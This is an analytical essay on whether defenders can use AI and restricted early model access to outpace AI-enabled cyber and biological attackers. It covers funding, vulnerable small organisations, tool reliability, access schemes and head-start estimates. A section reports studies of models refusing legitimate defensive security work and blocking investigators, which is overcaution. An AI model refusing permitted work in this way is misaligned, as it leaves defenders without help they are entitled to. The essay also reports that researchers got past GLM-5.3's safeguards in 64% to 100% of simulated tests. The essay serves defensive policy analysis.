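None of these defences has to wait for a dangerous-capability test. Toner points out that many preparations for AI misuse needn't involve AI, such as stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. Flu and Covid-19 are already good reasons to start. On this view, a lack of money and political will holds back biological defence, and giving defenders better models won't supply either.

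But governments seldom pay for protection against a threat they can't yet see, and Yudkowsky's complaint that even Covid-19 didn't bring massive investment in fast defences is still fair. A successful defence also earns little credit from voters, because they don't see the pandemic it prevented. A worrying AI test result could help by making the threat more visible, even if we learn nothing new from it about how to clean the air.

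Funding grew in 2025 and 2026. ARPA-H committed up to $156 million over five years to BREATHE. The UK Health Security Agency started a programme to develop wastewater monitoring for pandemic threats. The US president's budget request included Biothreat Radar, a sequencing system meant to deliver results within 24 hours. As recently as 2025, Grimm wrote in *Accelerating the Defensive Deployment of Pathogen Sequencing* that no American government programme used metagenomic sequencing at scale.

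Some of the new money comes from the AI industry. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba said the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants, although these also cover cybersecurity, AI safety and young people. The foundation's biological priorities include early detection, protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. OpenAI also offers developers of biological defences sponsored access to a specialised model, according to *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

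These sums pay mostly for research and trials. If ARPA-H spent its entire $156 million on $500 lamps, it could equip 312,000 small rooms, not counting installation costs. American public schools alone probably have far more rooms than that, since they employ more than three million teachers. SecureBio says that a detection system able to protect a whole country would need far more money than its grant.

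Cleaner air might attract more money if it paid for itself in years without a pandemic. ARPA-H cites expert estimates that poor indoor air contributes to more than $180 billion a year in American healthcare costs, and it requires BREATHE's systems to return 10% on the investment. A school could then justify the cost by having fewer children off sick. The care-home trials haven't shown savings on that scale, so the financial case depends largely on results from BREATHE's schools and hospitals, where the teams plan to collect up to four years of data.

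## Which defenders can turn access into protection

A browser maker, a large bank, a hospital, a water utility and a volunteer who maintains image-processing code can all subscribe to the same AI model. The browser maker can fix its own code and send the fix to its users within days. The bank can't fix most of the software it buys, but it has staff monitoring its network all night. Many hospitals and utilities can't fix their software or monitor their networks all night, and they can't easily switch off the machines that need patches. The volunteer can write a fix but can't install it on anyone else's computer.

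### Organisations that attackers used to ignore

Murphy and Stone use the term *trailing-edge organisations* for those with something important to protect but little money or staff for security. These organisations rely on old software and install patches slowly. Many have escaped serious attacks anyway, because there were too few skilled attackers to reach them all. Each attack needed a person to choose the target, adapt the exploit and explore the network. People with those skills could often earn a good living legally, and those who turned to crime risked arrest.

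Suppose a break-in at a small clinic has a 10% chance of earning the attacker $20,000. An attempt is worth $2,000 on average, so an attacker whose time costs $5,000 per attempt will leave the clinic alone. If AI cuts that cost to $200, the clinic becomes a profitable target, although nothing about it has changed. The clinic's D in the formula might always have been two years, but this did no harm while nobody was attacking.

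Murphy and Stone also expect AI to let less skilled people attack and to make attackers harder to identify, since investigators often recognise them by habits and reused tools. They expect defences to improve later than attacks. Many companies raise security spending only after a break-in, and the improvements can then take years.

### Who was attacked in 2025 and 2026

If Murphy and Stone are right, the number of attacks should rise, and a growing share should hit organisations that attackers used to ignore. The evidence is better for the increase in attacks than for the change in targets.

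SecurityBrief UK reports that the security company Black Kite counted 44% more ransomware incidents in 2025 than in 2023. But companies with annual revenues between $10 million and $1 billion accounted for a nearly constant share of incidents, between 72.1% and 74.6%, from January 2023 to June 2026. Incidents could still have shifted from the largest companies to the smallest without changing that share.

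The British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) covers smaller firms. For it, DSIT and the Home Office asked 2,112 businesses about the previous 12 months.

| Employees | Noticed a breach or attack | Victim of a cyber crime | Board member responsible for security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 42% | 17% | 29% |
| 10–49 | 46% | 24% | 37% |
| 50–249 | 65% | 41% | 52% |
| 250 or more | 69% | 48% | 68% |

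In the survey, 43% of all businesses noticed a breach or attack, the same as a year earlier, and the share hit by ransomware fell from 3% to 1%. Large firms may report more attacks partly because they are better at noticing them. The survey leaves out most public bodies, and its interviews ended in December 2025, four months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

According to Smart Industry's *SMBs, manufacturers are the most vulnerable to cyberattacks, Verizon report finds*, 96% of known ransomware victims were small or medium-sized businesses. The percentage would be even higher if attackers chose victims at random, because well over 99% of companies are small or medium-sized.

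The PaperCut campaign is only one case, but it is recent and fits the prediction better than any of these surveys. Nearly half of the servers the attacker broke into with AI agents belonged to schools and other educational organisations, and few attackers would have spent weeks of skilled work on a single school.

Trailing-edge organisations are also less able to stop an attack once it has begun. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that organisations with 100 to 250 employees stopped 34% of ransomware attacks before the attackers encrypted data or began extortion. Those with 3,001 to 5,000 employees stopped 46%.

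Most of the AI-assisted attacks on record are unsophisticated. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, with data up to November 2025, found that less than 2.5% of AI-assisted malware used rare techniques. Ordinary precautions should therefore work against most of it, but organisations that haven't taken them are still exposed.

### Staff, money and a list of machines

An organisation needs people to set up an AI tool and act on what it finds. In a workforce study by ISC2 (2025), an association of security professionals, 33% of respondents said their organisations couldn't afford enough security staff, and 29% said their organisations couldn't afford people with the right skills.

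AI may increase competition for these people. SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026) reports that 28.5% of security job advertisements in the G7 countries asked for AI skills, up from 14.2% a year earlier. Senior roles grew by 65% and junior roles by 5.9%, so employers are competing for experienced people and training few new ones. Murphy and Stone warn that if attacks rise across the economy, many companies will try to hire at the same time and some will find nobody.

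Security budgets are also nearly flat, and AI has become the main reason for new security spending, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Drives Cybersecurity Investment as Security Budgets Remain Nearly Flat* (2026). A team that buys an AI tool may therefore have to give up something else.

Even large companies have lacked a list of which software their machines run. In March 2017, the credit-reporting company Equifax learned of a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a free toolkit for building web applications. It patched most of its systems within days but missed one old application, because it relied on employees to remember which software each system used. Attackers got in through that application in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed in late July.

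Murphy and Stone think an AI that continuously catalogued Equifax's systems would probably have found the forgotten one. But an audit years earlier had found that Equifax needed an accurate inventory and automatic patching, and the company had done neither. Its security and IT departments answered to different executives and communicated badly. An AI could have repeated the audit's advice without giving anyone the authority to follow it, so Murphy and Stone recommend putting one senior person in charge.

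Some AI tools also take more work to install than others. A tool that reviews code works almost anywhere, because most programs are written in one of a few languages. But a tool that monitors a network has to fit each organisation's mix of old and new systems, and trailing-edge organisations often have the most awkward mixes.

### How many security teams use AI

Surveys of adoption give very different answers, largely because they ask different questions.

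| Survey | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ISC2, July 2025 | Professionals who use AI security tools in their work | 30% |
| Darktrace, 2026 | Organisations' sets of security tools that include AI | 77% |
| ISSA and Omdia, June 2026 | Organisations that use AI for security or plan to | 83% |

The lowest figure, from an ISC2 (2025) poll of 436 professionals, is the closest to actual use. ITPro's *Despite the hype, cybersecurity teams are still taking a cautious approach* adds that another 42% were exploring or testing such tools. Use has probably grown since then.

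The 77% figure comes from a survey by Darktrace, which sells AI security products, as summarized in Cloud Security Alliance's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). A company can own a product with an AI feature that nobody has switched on. The survey also found that adoption was growing much faster than trust or understanding.

Even when defenders actually use AI, their work doesn't necessarily get easier. *AI adoption rises as cybersecurity staff feel squeezed* (Tarre, 2026) reports that many professionals in the ISSA and Omdia survey said their jobs had become harder. None of these surveys measured whether the organisations that used AI became safer.

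### Tools reliable enough for critical work

A hospital also has to know how often a tool makes mistakes before letting it change anything important. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes the lack of standard quality checks and finds that no combination of current methods makes AI as reliable as critical work requires. There are few tests of AI agents, and their methods vary. An agent's mistakes can do more harm than a chatbot's because people have less chance to intervene.

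High reliability takes a lot of testing to establish. Suppose a hospital will accept at most one wrong shutdown in every 1,000 decisions. Testers would need to see about 3,000 decisions in a row without a wrong shutdown to be 95% confident that the tool met this standard. A new version of the model might behave differently, so they would have to start again after each major update.

An attacker whose tool works only one time in five has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts.

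Without a common standard, each buyer has to test the tools itself, and most don't. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites a World Economic Forum survey in which only 37% of organisations had a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them. In the British survey, only 24% of businesses using, adopting or considering AI had any practices for managing its security risks.

Legal responsibility for an AI agent's mistakes is unsettled too, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it is even harder to assign when several agents interact. Until this is clearer, a cautious manager has good reason to require human approval for every action, however much that delays the response.

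Murphy and Stone worry more about organisations that do nothing, because customers bear much of the harm from a data breach. They would let people sue a company that lost their data after failing to meet a minimum legal standard. They concede that small firms might not know about the law or respond to it, so they also want governments to subsidise security audits.

### When safeguards refuse defenders

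AI developers train models to refuse requests that look like hacking, but defenders often have to make such requests too, for example when an analyst asks how a piece of malware survives a restart.

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, counting vague answers that avoided the question as refusals.

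Models refused most often on some of the most useful work. They refused 43.8% of requests for help making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others.

Models refused students' requests more often when the students said they were authorised. They refused 21.8% of these requests, but 13.7% of the same requests after the researchers removed the statement. This is probably because attackers often claim to be security researchers, and a model has no way to check. Refusals like these could be a particular problem for automatic defence, because developers normally begin an agent's instructions by telling it what it is authorised to do. An agent may also leave the job undone after a refusal, whereas a person can reword the request.

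Newer models may refuse less, but commercial ones still blocked Hugging Face's investigators in July 2026. Hugging Face probably also lost time waiting for staff to respond at a weekend. The consultant Brian Williamson therefore goes too far when he concludes from this case, in an opinion piece for the policy institute CEPA, that AI defence matches AI attack as long as safeguards don't get in the way.

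Developers are trying to solve the problem by verifying who their users are. In February 2026, OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber, which automatically checks individuals' identities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes a model for verified users that refuses legitimate security work less often and can analyse programs without their source code. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that the company also monitors for misuse. This monitoring is necessary because attackers have a reason to steal verified accounts.

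The programme was due to grow to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Britain alone has about 1.4 million businesses of the kind the government surveyed, and a clinic with no security staff has nobody who could apply to join. In June, OpenAI therefore began letting approved security companies use its models in the services they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Until then, approved users had worked mainly on systems they owned or had permission to test.

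### Protection through central providers

The best reply to Murphy and Stone is that a small organisation may need no AI skill of its own if the companies that serve it have plenty. Its browser updates itself, its email provider filters out malicious messages, and its cloud provider patches the servers. A *managed security provider* can monitor its network for a fee. Keeping one analyst on duty at all hours takes about five full-time staff. No small clinic can afford that, but if 100 clinics shared the staff, each would pay for a twentieth of one full-time position.

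More small firms are buying this kind of help. In the British survey, 44% of businesses with fewer than ten employees had an external security provider, up from 39% a year earlier. Some of these providers may do little more than set up passwords and backups.

Nobody has measured how much of small organisations' exposure central providers remove, but a rough upper estimate is possible. Cyber Readiness Institute's *2026 Verizon Cyber Report* quotes Verizon's finding that 38% of small victims had compromised login details and 29% had unpatched devices at the edge of their networks. A good provider could patch those devices and require a second proof of identity at login, which would address up to 67% of cases if the two groups don't overlap. If only 44% of organisations have a provider, the share falls to about 30%. The true figure is probably lower, because this estimate combines British firms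 with victims worldwide and assumes that providers never fail, though firms without a provider still benefit from automatic browser updates and email filters.

Customers also remain responsible for some of their own settings. Even if a cloud provider patches every server, an intruder with a valid password can still get in. *Ransomware Resilience*, from WaterISAC, the American water industry's information-sharing body, cites an insurer's security firm that traced 67% of intrusions in the second quarter of 2026 to stolen login details used on exposed remote-access services. Many water utilities resemble the mid-sized companies that ransomware groups usually attack.

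The providers themselves are not always careful. Verizon found that only 23% of the outside suppliers it studied had fully fixed missing or weak second login checks on their cloud accounts. Suppliers took almost eight months to fix half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions. Outside companies played a part in 55% of breaches at small and medium-sized businesses, yet only 15% of British businesses review the risks from their immediate suppliers.

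Defenders that share a provider are also exposed to its failures. Suppose 500 clinics each have a 2% chance of a serious break-in every year, so about ten are hit in an average year. A shared provider cuts each clinic's own risk to 0.5%, but each year there is also a 0.5% chance of a break-in at the provider that reaches every clinic. The average falls to about five clinics a year, but in about one year out of 200, all 500 are hit at once and patients can't go to another clinic nearby.

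Central protection is weakest for equipment on the customer's own site. When researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, in 2014, owners of ordinary web servers could upgrade quickly. Users of firewalls and industrial control systems that contained OpenSSL had to wait weeks for the makers to adapt and test the fix, and they got no fix if the maker had gone out of business. A cloud provider can protect a hospital's email or a water utility's billing system in an afternoon, but the hospital's scanners and the utility's pumps still need an update from their makers and someone available to install it.

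## Giving defenders access first

When defenders need more time than attackers, a head start of at least D − A closes the gap, provided defenders use the time. In the four-stage example, the required head start was 79 days.

AI companies decide who gets a new model first, so they can give defenders a head start. Several did so in 2026, and the length of those head starts can now be compared with the time defence takes.

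### Why a head start always ends

Training the best model costs more every year, so a government can keep track of the few companies able to do it. But once someone has reached a given level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. Toner says a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Helping a beginner attack a power grid takes a fixed level of ability, so each year more people can afford a model that can do it.

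In AISI's July tests, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well on short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months before it. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28, at advertised prices.

Toner concludes that trying to keep dangerous AI from attackers indefinitely would require more and more intrusive controls and still fail. She would rather make good use of the adaptation buffer, the time before a new ability becomes widely available. To lengthen it, she suggests that developers delay open releases, which increases H in the formula, and that researchers predict dangerous abilities earlier, so that defenders finish part of D before day 0.

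The buffer can help even defenders who don't have the new model. A water company that learns in April what attackers will be able to do by September can spend the summer separating its pumps from its office network.

In a 2025 report, Ee and Kraprayoon coined the term *differential access* for giving defenders more benefit from AI than attackers get. Under this approach, developers spread low-risk tools as widely as possible, limit more capable ones to users they have checked, and reserve the most dangerous for a few trusted defenders. The approach also requires developers and governments to help defenders use the tools they receive.

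### Who got access, and on what terms

In 2026, developers chose very different terms.

| Scheme | Who got access | When | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more | April and June | Anthropic chooses the partners, and new ones must meet its security requirements |
| Trusted Access for Cyber (OpenAI) | Individuals and security teams | From February | Identity checks and monitoring, with fewer refusals for approved users |
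| Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Approved organisations get Mythos, anyone can get Fable | November | The same underlying model, with strong cyber and biology safeguards on Fable |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu AI) | Selected security partners, then everyone | August | Two weeks of controlled access before anyone can download the model |

Project Glasswing was the most selective at first. Anthropic then added organisations based in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

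OpenAI has given more people access and relied on verifying their identities. In June it made its specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable and more permissive, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

Anthropic later moved closer to OpenAI's approach. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model in two versions. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos, while the public gets Fable.

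Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu (Z.ai) delayed GLM-5.3's public release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable cyber models.

Zhipu's partners had the shortest head start, at two weeks. If GLM-5.3 really matched Mythos Preview, Glasswing's first partners had nearly five months, from early April to GLM-5.3's release in late August, and those who joined on 2 June had less than three.

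The head start is harder to quantify for OpenAI's scheme and for Fable. Attackers can use a restricted version from the first day, so the head start lasts only until they get round the safeguards, steal an approved account or download a model that is as good. In June, Anthropic said it did not have safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that did. By September it was more confident. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that all failed against Claude. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and a determined attacker would also try more sophisticated techniques.

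### When the US government withdrew the models

Defenders can also lose early access. In early June 2026, the White House set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. Less than two weeks later, according to *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026), it banned access to Mythos worldwide and blocked the public release of OpenAI's latest model. The paper says the government was reacting to a vulnerability that Anthropic claimed many openly available models shared.

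Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, 19 days later.

The ban did not slow developers of open-weight models, and Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the same month. Each day without Mythos therefore shortened the defenders' head start by a day. A partner that joined Glasswing on 2 June had at most 87 days before GLM-5.3's release. If it lost access for the whole ban, it lost more than a fifth of that time.

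The ban may have done less practical damage, because Anthropic's partners already had more flaws than they could check and patch, and they could keep working through them. A new partner that had not yet scanned its code lost more. The ban also showed defenders that they could suddenly lose a tool they relied on. An open-weight model doesn't carry that risk, because nobody can withdraw a copy that a hospital runs on its own computers.

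### How many months the head start lasts

Defenders lose their head start once a downloadable model is as good as the restricted one. The government testers based their estimates of four to seven months mostly on GLM-5.2. Several stronger open-weight models have appeared since.

The first was Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, the simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In another test, the best models built exploits that let an attacker run any code for about 20 of 41 browser flaws, while Kimi K3 built none.

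Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. An attacker who can try repeatedly cares more about the best attempt than the average one. Lags calculated from average scores may therefore overstate how long defenders have.

The estimates for GLM-5.3 disagree somewhat. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it 160 on an index of cyber skill compiled by the research group Epoch AI. March's GPT-5.4 scores 157 and April's Mythos Preview scores 165. That puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models, although some scores on the index come from only a few tests. Fasano and colleagues judged GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview similarly good at building complete exploits, which is a narrower skill. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage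 attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks before training Kimi K3.1 Pro, to make the model less dangerous. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws, the model solved 81% of the tasks, and a version trained with that material solved 90.5%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% three months earlier.

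The cuts probably did little to lengthen the head start. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, scored 85.7%, so an attacker could use that instead. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights became public on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Moonshot says Kimi still trails the best closed models, but a score on this test can't be converted into months of lag without scores for closed models with known release dates.

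The best estimate is still four to seven months, but defenders would be wise to plan for the lower end. Epoch AI found that the lag in general ability averaged four months in early 2026. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, but by its own account, the first open-weight model of that kind arrived less than three months later.

### Which defences fit into that time

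Suppose a developer gives defenders a model four to seven months (about 120 to 210 days) before attackers have anything as good. Suppose also that attackers strike the day they get a comparable model, so A is zero, and that software makers take 20 days to find and patch a flaw, as in the invented hospital case.

| What needs protection | Defender time (D) | Protected within 120 days | Protected within 210 days |
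|---|---|---|---|
| Browsers | Days to about three months | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| Company servers | Three weeks to more than a year | About 80% | About 87% |
| Plants with one shutdown a year | 56 to 421 days | About 18% | About 42% |
| People who need a vaccine against a new pathogen | At least 343 days from its identification, at Moderna's pace | None | None |

Browser makers can easily deliver fixes within the lead time. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws and delivered the fixes by the end of April, months before GLM-5.3 appeared. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest that a few weeks might have been enough for companies that control important software, such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks. That is plausible for Mozilla because its browser updates itself, but Palo Alto Networks' customers may have to schedule their firewall updates themselves.

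Even for browsers, a head start only lets defenders fix the flaws that the new model finds in existing code. Developers keep adding new flaws, and Mozilla publishes fixes before it ships them to users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an attack from the Firefox experiments that reads a user's files and steals saved passwords as soon as the user loads a web page. Once attackers have a model that can build such an attack from a published fix, Mozilla has to get each new fix to users within days or hide it until the update is ready.

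Most **company servers** can also be patched within the head start. The percentages in the table assume that companies patch at the pace Qualys measured in 2025 for flaws that attackers were already using. During a head start, though, the patch may look like routine maintenance, so many companies will probably wait longer. Skilled attackers can also study the patches to find the flaws without waiting for AI to do it, so some attacks will come before the head start ends.

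Most **industrial plants** couldn't install a patch in time. The hypothetical plant needed 36 days to prepare one with AI's help, then had to wait for its annual shutdown to install it. If shutdowns fall at random, fewer than half of such plants would finish even within seven months. But nearly all of them could separate their controllers from the office network in that time, without early access to the model.

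A head start of this length isn't enough to develop a vaccine against an unknown pathogen, because work can't begin until someone identifies the pathogen. AISI cautions that its estimate of the cyber lag doesn't apply to other abilities, so the head start in biology could be longer or shorter. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want governments to begin the slow preparations before a dangerous model appears. When OpenAI said its models were close to helping beginners make known pathogens, Toner considered the warning clear enough to start on defences against those pathogens.

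### Whether weaker defenders can use the time

The table is based on the assumption that someone will find and fix the flaws. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that the head start will be wasted unless hospitals, ports and utilities get more than access to the model and some free computing time. Even among projects that received Anthropic's reports directly, maintainers were known to have released patches for only about one in eight flaws by November.

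They compare the problem to China's experience with Covid-19. Strict controls kept the virus out for about two years, but China's vaccines were less potent than mRNA ones and many elderly people remained unvaccinated. When the controls ended, a wave of deaths followed.

One proposal is modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for Covid-19 vaccines. A government would first choose which defenders to help, picking those that protect many others, such as cloud companies, or whose failure would be disastrous, such as water and electricity suppliers. Developers, suppliers and operators would then turn the AI model into tools that work in a hospital or waterworks, and engineers would install them on site. Governments could also promise to buy any tool that met a set standard, which would give companies a reason to build it.

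This answers the objection only if most of the preparation happens early. Ee and Kraprayoon say that training skilled people could take years, so a hospital that starts training an engineer in April can't expect to be safe by August. The engineers, test sites and contracts need to be in place before the next dangerous model exists. Otherwise the head start mostly helps the companies that needed it least, such as Mozilla.

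### Who chooses, and who can check

Ee and Kraprayoon also criticise the first Glasswing group for being mostly large American firms. Starting with these firms is reasonable, since a fix in a widely used browser or operating system protects people in every country. But a hospital that relies on software from a small local company gains nothing if nobody scans that software.

The June expansion partly answered this criticism, and OpenAI has proposed extending its scheme to democratic allies. But developers still decide who qualifies, and organisations with weak security may not meet the requirements for tools that could improve it. There is a reason for those requirements, since an attacker who broke into a partner's systems could use the model too.

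Outsiders also can't easily check whether the model is as dangerous as its developer says. If it isn't, the restrictions delay useful work for little benefit. Axios noted in June that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without Mythos, and that the security firm AISLE claimed to outperform it in several tests. If so, attackers could find those flaws too, and defenders had a shorter head start than the dates suggest.

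Independent tests by AISI and CAISI can show how well a restricted model attacks a simulated network and when an open-weight model catches up, but they don't measure how much safer Glasswing's partners became.

### How long restrictions can hold

Attackers might also get the model early by stealing it. A rival can copy much of its ability by training another model on its answers. Ee and Kraprayoon consider this technique, called *distillation*, extremely hard to prevent. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call restriction brittle because it relies on a single barrier. One discovery that made training much cheaper could remove that barrier, and the damage would be worse if society had prepared no other defenses.

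They warn that making the barrier last longer would require increasingly severe measures. Governments might have to license open-weight models and perhaps even restrict where AI researchers can move. But they accept that modest steps, such as testing models before release, could give defenders useful time.

The objection is strongest against relying on a head start of several years. Fixing a browser takes weeks, so a head start would cover much of that work even if theft cut it from five months to two, but two months wouldn't be enough for most plants.

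### Whether wide access would protect more people

When Zhipu launched GLM-5.3, it argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, as Baptista and Chen report. Clem Delangue makes a similar case in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He heads Hugging Face, which used an open-weight model to investigate July's attack, and he says that a system that stops one attack can help to stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open releases, replies in the same article that a ransomware group can change its methods in a week but a hospital can't.

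Both arguments can be right, depending on what attackers already have. Suppose a small software company needs 60 days to fix its code with a new model, and attackers need 5. If everyone gets the model on day 0, the company's gap is 55 days. If selected defenders get it first and everyone else, including the company, gets it on day 140, the gap is still 55 days but starts 140 days later. The company may have received patches for other software in the meantime.

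If attackers instead get an equally good open-weight model on day 140 while the company has to wait until day 200 for approval, the company starts 60 days behind and the gap grows to 115 days. The company could use the open-weight model too, but only if it has the computers and staff to run it.

The case for restricting a model is strongest at first and weakens as other models catch up. If GLM-5.3 really matched Mythos Preview, then from late August keeping Mythos Preview from a legitimate small company gave little protection against attackers. In June, when Project Glasswing had about 200 partners, Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.
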